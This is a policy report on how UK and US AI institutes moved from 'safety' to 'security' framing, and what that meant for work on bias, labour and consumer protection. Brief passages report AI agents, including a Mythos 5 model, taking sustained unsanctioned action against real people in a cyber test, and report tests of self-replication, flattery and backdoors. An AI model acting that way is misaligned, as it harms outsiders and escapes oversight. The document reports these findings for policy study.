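# Objections to the shift from AI safety to AI security, from AI ethics and civil liberties

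## What changed when AI safety became AI security, and who objects?

Governments first set up public bodies to study advanced AI in late 2023, and they called the subject AI safety. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced one of the same name. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The new names are part of a wider change, the security turn, in which governments and the companies that build the most capable models came to treat the risks of AI mainly as a matter of national security and crime after 2024. Researchers in AI ethics, civil-liberties groups and some AI safety researchers object to this change.

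The institutes are small. AISI has roughly 100 employees, some of them from the intelligence agencies, and £360 million of government money, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million for 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express. AISI also has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the laboratories' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. A body like that matters mostly through what it chooses to examine, which is why so much of the quarrel is about remits, the subjects that public bodies have to cover.

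Safety means preventing harm from any source, while security means defending against someone who intends harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent down a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the recipient detect garbling by static. But an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum, so guarding against deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a fault that occurs by accident once in a million times may occur every time if an attacker controls the conditions that trigger it. Lin and colleagues classify bias as a safety problem, along with design flaws and misaligned objectives. A medical system can be well protected against data theft and still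 be unsafe because it is biased. An institute that took the word "security" literally would therefore drop bias, the ethicists' main subject, as well as the case that most worries many safety researchers, in which a system goes badly wrong without being attacked.

Engineers use "AI security" to mean protecting a model from attackers, while ministers mostly use it to mean protecting the country from people who use a model as a weapon.

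### Security as a political act

Securitization theory, from international relations, describes what happens when an issue is treated as a matter of security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and they and their colleagues became known as the Copenhagen School. They study what somebody does by calling something a threat, leaving aside whether the threat is real. Stritzel's *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (2007) traces the idea to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that some utterances are acts, as when saying "I promise" makes a promise. In this theory, a speaker securitizes an issue by declaring that it endangers the survival of something valued (the "referent object") and that the danger justifies measures outside normal politics. Until an audience accepts the claim, the speaker has made only an attempt, called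 a "securitizing move". E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for beginners, summarizes the analysis as security for whom, from what, and by whom.

For AI, the speakers are ministers, legislators, company executives and researchers. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned of foreign adversaries turning AI into a weapon. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats his speech as a clear statement of the security view.

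What the speakers want to protect varies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. In its 2019 report the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, referred to China 696 times. Military themes made up 10.7 per cent of the codings in that report, against 1.6 per cent in President Biden's executive order on AI of 2023; for regulation the figures were 3.3 and 20.3 per cent. Both documents invoke the nation's security, but the commission had an enemy in mind and the White House a risk to manage. Technical organisations mostly named humanity as the thing in danger. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, counts in this analysis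 as a securitizing text as well. That is awkward for anyone who blames the turn on soldiers and spies alone. (Twenty-five texts can't establish a trend, and nearly all of the security turn came after their authors had written them.)

Exceptional measures are rarer than the rhetoric suggests. Biden's order required developers of very large models to report on their training and testing, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that drug makers and airlines already do similar things. A state crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would be exceptional. The temporary export restrictions of June 2026 arguably were too. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the US government used them to shut foreign users out of two commercial models from the laboratory Anthropic.

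In the review article *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Thierry Balzacq and his co-authors complain that the theory's founders made the audience's consent the test of success but said very little about how to recognise it. There may also be several audiences who disagree. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough for him to go to war.

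The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed American national-security professionals between April and July 2026. According to its report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), 72 per cent of them ranked adversarial misuse among the top three threats from AI. The accompanying release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that a majority also put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership. Because the survey covered professionals, it is not evidence of voters' consent.

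The Copenhagen scholars themselves distrusted the move they had described. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they were wary because security talk puts the state at the centre and can lead to escalating responses that escape the limits of law and ordinary politics. Many of the objections to AI security are versions of the same concern.

### The three groups

AI ethics is a tradition of research and advocacy about AI systems already in use. It covers whom they discriminate against, whose jobs they worsen, who holds power over them and who is responsible for the damage. The tradition includes the AI Now Institute in New York, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. Its members fear that governments will stop examining these problems. Discussing the British renaming, Michael Birtwistle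 of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, that a range of harms might go unaddressed and that it was unclear who else would take them on. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West also argue in AI Now's report *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risk is helping to excuse military systems from the standards that engineers apply to systems such as nuclear plants.

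Civil-liberties organisations, such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation in the United States and Liberty in Britain, aim to protect citizens from the state. They worry about what police forces and intelligence agencies will do with AI once a legal exemption or secrecy classification hides the work. People on the national-security right share some of this concern. Maginnis (2026), who has tracked threats to American security for half a century, warns in *We could win the AI war*, on Fox News, that the country could win that war and lose its freedoms.

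AI safety researchers try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether from misuse or from its makers losing control of it. The Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Policy come from this tradition. They have got some of what they wanted, as government experts now test whether models can help with bioweapons and cyberattacks. But in the week Britain renamed its institute, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) objected that the institute would now address only harms with a perpetrator, which it likened to worrying about who the pilot is and ignoring the aeroplane. AI safety researchers also disagree about whether to frame AI as a matter of national security. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has co-written a strategy of deterrence between AI powers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher,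 described advanced AI as a contest between the free world and China in a widely read 2024 essay. The reply *Against Aschenbrenner* accuses him of helping to create the dangerous world he claims only to describe.

Ethics and safety researchers were already at odds before the shift to AI security. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Gebru and her co-authors on a well-known critique of language models replied that the letter focused on hypothetical future dangers and ignored harms that companies were already causing. The extinction statement revived the argument that May. By 2024 the dispute extended to the design of institutions. Qi and colleagues mention a panel of the US National AI Advisory Committee at which some speakers disliked the widening definition of AI safety,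 while others said the new American institute could not meet its objectives without a wide one.

### Turning points, 2024 to 2026

- June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes his essay, "Situational Awareness".
- November 2024: A commission that advises Congress on China recommends a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note.
- January 2025: President Trump rescinds Biden's 2023 order on AI.
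- February 2025: Vance says in Paris that the future of AI will not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", in the words Axios reported; Britain and the United States decline to sign the summit's declaration.
- February 2025: Britain renames its institute.
- March 2025: Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI publish "Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes that great powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects.
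- June 2025: The United States renames its institute.
- July 2025: The US Defense Department awards contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- April 2026: Anthropic keeps its Mythos model from the public for fear of its hacking ability; AISI is the only government body outside America to test it, The Indian Express reports.
- June 2026: The United States temporarily restricts the export of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
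- 1 September 2026: Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to approved partners and, for the first time, gives AISI no access before release, according to ITPro.
- Late September 2026: The White House reportedly asks OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials have tested them; the source is Politico, by way of ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

### The charges

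The critics' case comes down to three serious charges. The first is that bias, labour and consumer harms are no longer in the remits of the public bodies that deal with AI, and no other body has taken them up, so people whom automated systems already treat unjustly have fewer places to turn. The second is that secrecy and surveillance have grown, because officials who call AI a security matter can withhold test results, exempt their own agencies from the rules and sift personal data without oversight from courts and legislatures. The third is that the leading laboratories, which had promised to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit, now sell militaries AI systems that nobody has shown to be reliable enough for war.

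### Framing, practice and cause

Critics often treat three claims as one: that officials and companies now talk about AI differently, that public bodies now do different work, and that the change in language caused the change in work. Someone could accept any one of these claims and still doubt the next.

The names and speeches clearly show a change in language, but there is a dispute over whether the institute's focus changed too. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, insisted in 2025 that the institute had focused on security from the start, which would make the new name little more than an accurate label. Meyer replies that the institute had also taken on bias in transport and emergency systems and the manipulation of public opinion, and had invited grant applications on those subjects.

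The words an institution uses are a poor guide to the work it does. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) mapped which words appear together in European, American and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese. They conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things. Their evidence comes from documents, not budgets or inspections, so it is more useful as a warning against inferring practice from language than as a description of practice. The AI Security Institute is a small example. Under its new name, its website still features a large study of how chatbots persuade people, which few readers would expect from the word "security".

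In March 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that talk of securitisation went well beyond what had happened. He described securitisation as a spectrum, with the Manhattan Project near one end and the internet near the other. He placed American AI still close to the internet, with military contracts a tiny part of the defence budget. The export restrictions and the White House's reported requests of 2026 have since moved it some way towards the Manhattan Project.

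Leicht also gives the best account of how talk might cause the change. Established laboratories can use close ties with government to keep newcomers out. Safety advocates find that Republicans who would never regulate AI as a commercial product may listen to arguments for regulating it as a strategic one. Everyone else then recasts their proposals to fit the trend, and money and policy follow. This account of the incentives is plausible, but he does not show that it explains any particular decision. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* proposes a different mechanism, in which policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security gain an almost irresistible argument against meaningful regulation. That fits 2025 rather well but 2026 less so, because by then the Trump administration, which had mocked safety in Paris, was considering model-vetting rules that resembled the British approach.

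Other explanations do not depend on framing. Meyer read the British change as an effort to align with Washington, where the new administration disliked both regulation and anything resembling diversity policy. Models also became much better at hacking, which would push both the language and the work towards security. Sometimes the cause may be administrative. In February 2025 the US administration planned to dismiss probationary staff across the federal government, a category that covered most of the US AI Safety Institute because the institute was so new. Axios could not tell whether the administration was targeting their work on AI safety or whether they were just the easiest people to fire.

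## What did the British institute stop covering?

The British institute is a good test of the charge that bias was dropped from public remits, because ministers put the change in writing. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's press release of 2 November 2023, promised that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. Fifteen months later, a different government announced the institute's new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* and said that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". People dispute whether the 2023 promise ever described the institute's work.

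### The promise and the renaming

The fullest version of the promise is in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the institute. Its "Evaluation priorities" section lists four areas in which the institute would test models: abilities that could help criminals and other attackers, effects on society, the strength of companies' safeguards, and loss of human control. Effects on society included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation and damage to democracy. DSIT also suggested that the institute might develop techniques for finding bias in training data. Both safety and security were in scope, and DSIT expected the list of areas to grow with the institute.

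The government that launched the institute at the Bletchley Park summit wasn't consistent about whether bias was a safety issue. Its *AI Safety Summit introduction*, a paper for the summit, left bias, discrimination and mass automation to existing international bodies and to each country's domestic policy. But Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, told a Commons committee that he thought unacceptable bias in an AI system was "a safety risk", according to a UK Parliament transcript.

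Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who renamed the institute, maintained that its work "won't change". Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in the written statement *AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that the team's work didn't centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, that his department was handling those subjects instead. It was doing so through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies for bias, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that a system is fit to use.

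A DSIT spokesperson went further than the minister and told UKTN, a technology news site, that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". This is wrong about the original plan, because DSIT had put biased outputs under the heading "Evaluation priorities". Kyle's claim that the work did not centre on bias is easier to defend, because bias was only one part of one of the four areas.

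### Three objections

The critics who spoke up that February had different concerns. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent, in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut any attention to bias in AI applications from the AI Security Institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI, a warning relevant to a government counting on AI for growth.

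His examples are imperfect, because DSIT had set the institute up to study the most advanced models and the software behind such government scandals has tended to be much simpler. The institute might never have examined it under either name. Birtwistle's stronger point was that the state had made a commitment and nobody could say who would now honour it. Meyer asked the government who might monitor bias in the institute's place, but had received no reply by the time he published.

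Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at Full Fact, a fact-checking charity in London, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development". He was concerned about transparency as much as bias. He argued that if the government stopped asking what data companies train their models on, it would leave those decisions to the biggest internet platforms, when they ought to be made in public. The announcement of the new name did not mention training data, so Dudfield was drawing an inference. It was a reasonable one, because the 2023 press release had said the institute would provide tools such as the ability to analyse training data for bias.

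Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, focused on the British institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, rather than on bias. She took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier models in defence, and she welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate the dangers. She warned that attackers can exploit weaknesses in such models and extract sensitive data from them, and she feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would let military systems be declared safe before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluators whom industry partnerships could not influence. The government had announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release as the institute's new name.

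Two facts suggest that she read too much into the announcement. Kyle told Onwurah that the institute was working with the defence laboratory to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, meaning knowledge that could serve either medicine or a weapons programme. This is different from checking whether a soldier can rely on a model. DSIT had also said in 2023 that the institute would not declare any system safe. Still, if the institute is not assessing military systems, it does not meet her demand that someone independent do so.

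### What the institute published

The institute once ran a good test for bias in models. In a February 2024 account of its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described how its researchers invented teenagers with various school interests, hobbies and personalities, then had a language model play the part of a friend, as some apps do, and recommend a career to each of them. The researchers changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, so any difference in the advice had to come from that change.

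When the researchers described one teenager, who liked French and history, as having affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time and a historian 4 per cent. With less affluent parents, it recommended diplomat 13 per cent of the time and historian 74 per cent. The researchers chose careers because bad advice about them could cost someone money, whereas many earlier tests measured bias in ways that had no obvious consequence for anyone. They also repeated an earlier academic study of image generators with newer models and found that the pictures had improved but the stereotypes remained.

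But this was a demonstration for the Bletchley summit, and the institute was already changing its focus. In the same account, it announced that its work on society would concentrate on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on users' minds and beliefs. It described the societal part of its tests of new models as a study of how AI affects the people who interact with it and what they use it for, and no longer listed bias. This change came a year before the renaming, while the government that had made the original promise was still in office.

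The appointments of early 2024 fit the same pattern. In *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report as the institute's chair, Hogarth (2024) announced that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead the work on societal impacts. He also reported that Rumman Chowdhury, who had once run Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, would not continue as a research director, and that the institute would find other ways to work with her. These changes are weak evidence, though, because David Krueger, a safety researcher, left at the same time. The institute's first technical results, published that May, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not bias (*Fourth progress report*).

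The table below compares what the institute published before and after February 2025. It draws mainly on the institute's blog, *Updates on AISI's work*, up to late October 2026.

| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Tests of career advice and image generators (February 2024) | No blog title or summary mentions it |
| Persuasion and politics | Named as a concern in 2023 | Study of chatbots and voters (September 2025); study of persuasion in the journal *Science* (December 2025) |
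| Chatbots and their users | Study of whether people want AI to be more human-like (September 2024) | Findings on emotional support (December 2025); study of flattery by chatbots (April 2026); test of whether systems admit to being AI (June 2026) |
| Work | None | Pilot study of productivity (February 2026) |
| Resilience of society | Call for grant applications (October 2024) | 20 grants (April 2025); a dedicated team (summer 2025) |
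| Loss of control | Tests of autonomous systems (May 2024); plans for safety cases (August 2024) | Test of self-replication (spring 2025); research on controlling AI agents; 60 alignment grants (February 2026) |

The institute's blog did not mention bias in more than two years of posts, which is fairly strong evidence that bias was not a line of work. The blog is an incomplete record, though, and a technical paper could include a finding about bias without mentioning it in the title.

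The rest of the table suggests that the institute did not abandon societal harm altogether, since it includes work on voters, flattery and loneliness, which are not obviously matters of national security. Meyer wrote on the day of the announcement that the institute was no longer monitoring societal risks. Seven weeks later it announced 20 grants for research on what it calls systemic safety, apparently from the scheme whose call for applications he had cited as evidence of the old remit. That summer the AI Security Institute set up a Societal Resilience Team to monitor how organisations use frontier models and to report the risks to government, including the risk that operators will act on incorrect outputs. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported that over a third of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

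Most of the later research is about how AI affects people in general, such as whether it changes their opinions or makes them more productive. The career-advice test checked whether a model treats a poor teenager worse than a rich one. The ethicists mean this kind of unequal treatment when they talk about bias, and the institute's public work after early 2024 largely doesn't cover it.

The institute also kept working on loss of control. Meyer thought that it no longer appeared to be focusing on this risk, and the Center for AI Policy expected it to address only harms with a human perpetrator. Kyle had given them some reason to think so in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, where he declared that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". Yet he ended his letter to Onwurah by warning that risks might come "from the models themselves"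 as well as from people misusing them. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* reported that the institute's first agenda under its new name put increasing emphasis on alignment and control, which means getting models to behave as intended and limiting the damage when they don't. The institute also found that models' success rate on tests of self-replication rose from 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, although it saw no sign of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

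### Did another body take up bias?

Kyle answered that his department was dealing with the subject, and he named two programmes. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports people who are developing remedies, and the work on assurance is supposed to help the whole economy adopt AI responsibly. Both are worth having, but neither has government scientists testing one of the most advanced models to measure whom it disadvantages, as the institute's researchers had done. Kyle also described both programmes as already under way, so nothing had moved from the institute to the department.

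British equality law still applies to an employer or council that uses a biased system. But a legal claim usually starts after somebody has been harmed, and the institute was set up to test models both before and after their release.

In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the incoming prime minister, scrapped DSIT and merged its responsibilities into a new business department, as ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported. According to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, AI regulation went to the business department and misinformation to the culture department. AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* adds that the Office for Equality and Opportunity moved from the Cabinet Office to the housing ministry in the same reshuffle. The bias programmes presumably moved to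 the business department with the rest of AI regulation, but a citizen would have had some trouble finding out which minister was now responsible for biased AI.

### Dropped, small or moved?

The institute's work on bias was probably never large, and very little of it was left by the time Kyle announced that the institute would not focus on bias. The only such work on the public record is two demonstrations from the institute's first months. The institute turned towards psychology and persuasion in February 2024 and left bias out of its first technical results that May.

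The critics still had grounds for complaint, because the government withdrew a commitment that might have come to matter more as the institute grew. In early 2024 the institute had about two dozen researchers, too few to test for everything. By September 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. A few of those people could have run the career-advice test on every major new model and published the scores. DSIT had written in 2023 that the areas of testing would probably expand, but the institute's coverage of bias shrank.

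DSIT's 2023 paper also contains a better defence of the narrowing than any that Kyle offered. In it, officials argued that only governments can test whether a model gives dangerous help with weapons, because testers need very sensitive knowledge. They also wanted the institute to concentrate on research that universities and companies could not or would not do. Academics can study bias without a security clearance, and the image-generator test repeated work they had already done. On this view, a small public body should spend its money on subjects that nobody else can cover. The argument's weakness is that outside researchers mostly have to wait until a company releases a model, while the institute has often been able to test one beforehand, when the company can still fix what the testers find.

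The claim that the work moved elsewhere has the least support. Ministers cited programmes that already existed and did different work, then abolished the department that ran them.

### How people judged the institute in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026 the institute was closer to the centre of power than it was under DSIT. In September the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would also advise the prime minister's new AI Taskforce on security. The institute now gives its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", a description that would also have fit it in 2023, when it was called the AI Safety Institute.

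The institute's technical work was well regarded. The Mint column called it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models and praised it for having no commercial conflicts of interest. But that same year, the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved that way.

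Most of the criticism now concerned what the institute could make companies do. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in Parliament's magazine *The House*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder. That October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised stronger protections against AI threats, with AISI among the bodies involved. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied, in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that he had offered no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Her colleague had complained in 2025 about what the institute examined.

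The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a view similar to Polo's. The Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the MPs recognised the institute's expertise but wanted it to supply evidence to a separate regulator with legal powers, including the power to stop a company from deploying a model. They wanted ministers to decide which risks society should accept. The committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of any definition of unacceptable harm. The list does not mention bias or discrimination, though ministers could include them in that definition.

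## What happened to bias, labour and consumer protection in Washington?

During 2025 the Trump administration withdrew advice about discriminatory hiring software, changed what outside researchers would work on with the US AI Safety Institute, and deleted articles that warned consumers about AI. The changes affected several agencies, and officials made many of them by quietly editing contracts and websites. British ministers, by contrast, announced that one institute would not focus on bias. The critics are mostly right about what the administration removed, but it is harder to show that the shift to security caused the changes, because officials usually gave other reasons.

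### Bias

The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. It worked with a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. In early March 2025 NIST sent members an updated version of the research agreement they sign with it. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, NIST instructed the consortium's scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The previous agreement had encouraged them to find and correct discriminatory behaviour in AI models, particularly behaviour related to gender, race, age and economic inequality.

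Biometric Update traces the new wording to Executive Order 14179, which President Trump issued in January 2025 against "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas" in AI. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the campaign against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

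The researchers used "bias" to mean unequal treatment of different groups, while Trump used it to mean political slant. A model can have either fault without the other, but the administration regarded efforts to correct unequal treatment as a source of political slant. In July 2025 Trump signed an order that barred federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias, and Michigan Public (2025) reports that the definition included diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Under that definition, a researcher's attempt to make a model fairer may count as adding bias.

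The March agreement affected safety researchers as well as ethicists, since it dropped "AI safety" along with "AI fairness". The institute itself looked likely to close, as its director had left and NIST was reportedly preparing to lay off 497 people. But Fortune (2025) pointed out that Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, had highly praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing. He later kept the institute under another name.

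Lutnick announced the change to CAISI on 3 June 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the centre's duties. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to examine foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and other covert behaviour, and to help resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The list does not mention discrimination, jobs or consumers, although the words "such as" would let CAISI add other risks.

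Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed the announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, called the change "the continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). His reason was that CAISI would still evaluate models and look for security vulnerabilities and for risks in both domestic and foreign systems.

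Carson has a good case that the mission continued if its core was testing advanced models for severe dangers. In March 2024, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, described plans to reduce the risks from models and to watermark content so that people could tell synthetic material from real, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. Bias was not prominent in that account either. But a university that had joined the consortium to study discrimination would probably have disagreed that the mission continued, and Carson was speaking after months in which the institute had seemed likely to close. He also urged lawmakers to give CAISI enough resources and authority, which suggests that he didn't think the new name had settled much.

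Next, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, told NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide for organisations that build or use AI. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noticed that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. Officials seem to have based the list more on politics than on the framework's contents.

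NIST has been slow to carry out the instruction. In 2026 its page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* still described the document as "being revised". The original version, which remains online, lists "fair with their harmful biases managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside safety, security and privacy. NIST could delete every reference to diversity programmes and still keep that phrase, because a company can check its software for unequal error rates without running a diversity programme. It will be unclear whether federal advice on bias has survived until NIST publishes the new version.

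After a quiet period, the consortium returned in May 2026 as the NIST AI Consortium, with six task groups. One of them, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), has little to do with discrimination despite its name. NIST describes it as a project with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Its purpose is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Analysts need to know when a model is reasoning badly, but this work doesn't help a job applicant whom a model has marked down.

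Another of the groups will develop tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts, and it could in principle study discrimination. NIST doesn't mention the subject in describing it. The list of expertise that NIST sought from new members in October 2026 includes security vulnerabilities, economic analysis and "workforce skills", but neither fairness nor safety. (The list refers to "super intelligence" throughout. An executive order had told agencies to use that term in place of artificial intelligence, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, and CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

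Outsiders will struggle to check what the groups do. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may describe their involvement only in an approved paragraph about "innovative and secure development and use of AI". NIST also wants to clear their opinion articles in advance.

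### Labour

Two agencies that had advised employers about AI at work withdrew material within about a week of Trump's return to office in January 2025. Cullen (2025) reported in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against employment discrimination, had removed a set of documents warning that AI tools could worsen discrimination. The Labor Department, which covers pay, leave and working conditions, had already withdrawn a guide to good practice that called on developers and employers to be transparent.

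The Labor Department also removed an April 2024 bulletin on how employers could break existing law by using AI, according to *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. The bulletin covered the statutes on wages, family leave, nursing mothers and lie-detector tests. For instance, an employer who relies on monitoring software that counts only keystrokes as working time may underpay someone who was reading or on the telephone.

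The laws remained in force after the advice was removed. Husch Blackwell, another law firm, told employers that their legal risks had not changed. Adam Forman, an employment lawyer quoted by Epstein Becker Green, recommended that employers keep consulting the withdrawn documents to help them comply with current law and prepare for new state laws. The EEOC's enforcement plan for 2024 to 2028, which gives priority to employers' use of technology, also stayed in effect at first because the commission had too few members to change it.

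These reassurances are accurate, but they come from lawyers who advise employers. A company can pay a lawyer to explain the law when the government stops explaining it. An applicant rejected by a program may not know that one was involved, and official guidance was one of the few free ways to find out what to ask.

The critics have a stronger case on enforcement, which matters more than guidance. Trump fired Charlotte Burrows, who had led the EEOC and often warned about AI in hiring. TechTarget's *Trump actions could undermine EEOC AI bias efforts* called her removal unprecedented. The administration also prioritized relying less on disparate impact, as Seyfarth's *Workplace Governance Under the Trump Administration* describes. Under that legal theory, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if nobody meant to discriminate. The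 theory suits claims about software particularly well. A program trained on past hiring decisions may reject older applicants at a high rate although no one at the company wanted it to, so a lawyer who has to prove intent will find very little evidence of it.

Some states have moved in the other direction, so a worker's protection from a biased program depends a good deal on where the worker lives. Illinois amended its civil-rights law in 2024 to cover employers whose use of AI has a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intended it. Forman expected the federal retreat to make state and local lawmakers more eager to act. CSET notes that Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws but abandoned it after opposition. The White House's Action Plan, as quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, instead proposed withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome" rules,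 while leaving states free to pass "prudent laws".

### Consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including those that involve AI. In August 2025 it deleted "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm", an article from Lina Khan's time as chair under President Biden, and gave no reason, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*. Gizmodo lists two other deleted articles, one about consumers' complaints about AI and one arguing for "open-weights" models, whose numerical settings anyone can inspect. Common Dreams adds that the FTC had already taken down four years of business guidance in March, including consumer-protection advice about AI. All of this comes from reporting by the magazine WIRED.

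The deleted article matters little if the FTC still brings cases, so the agency's treatment of Rytr is more revealing. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant with more than 40 uses, including drafting customer testimonials. In 2024 the FTC filed a complaint against the company and obtained a consent order, a binding settlement that restricts what a company may do. A year later the agency set the order aside, saying that it burdened AI innovation and that the original complaint had not established a violation. The law firm Hogan Lovells concluded that the FTC would now want evidence of consumer harm before calling a product unfair, particularly one with both lawful and unlawful uses.

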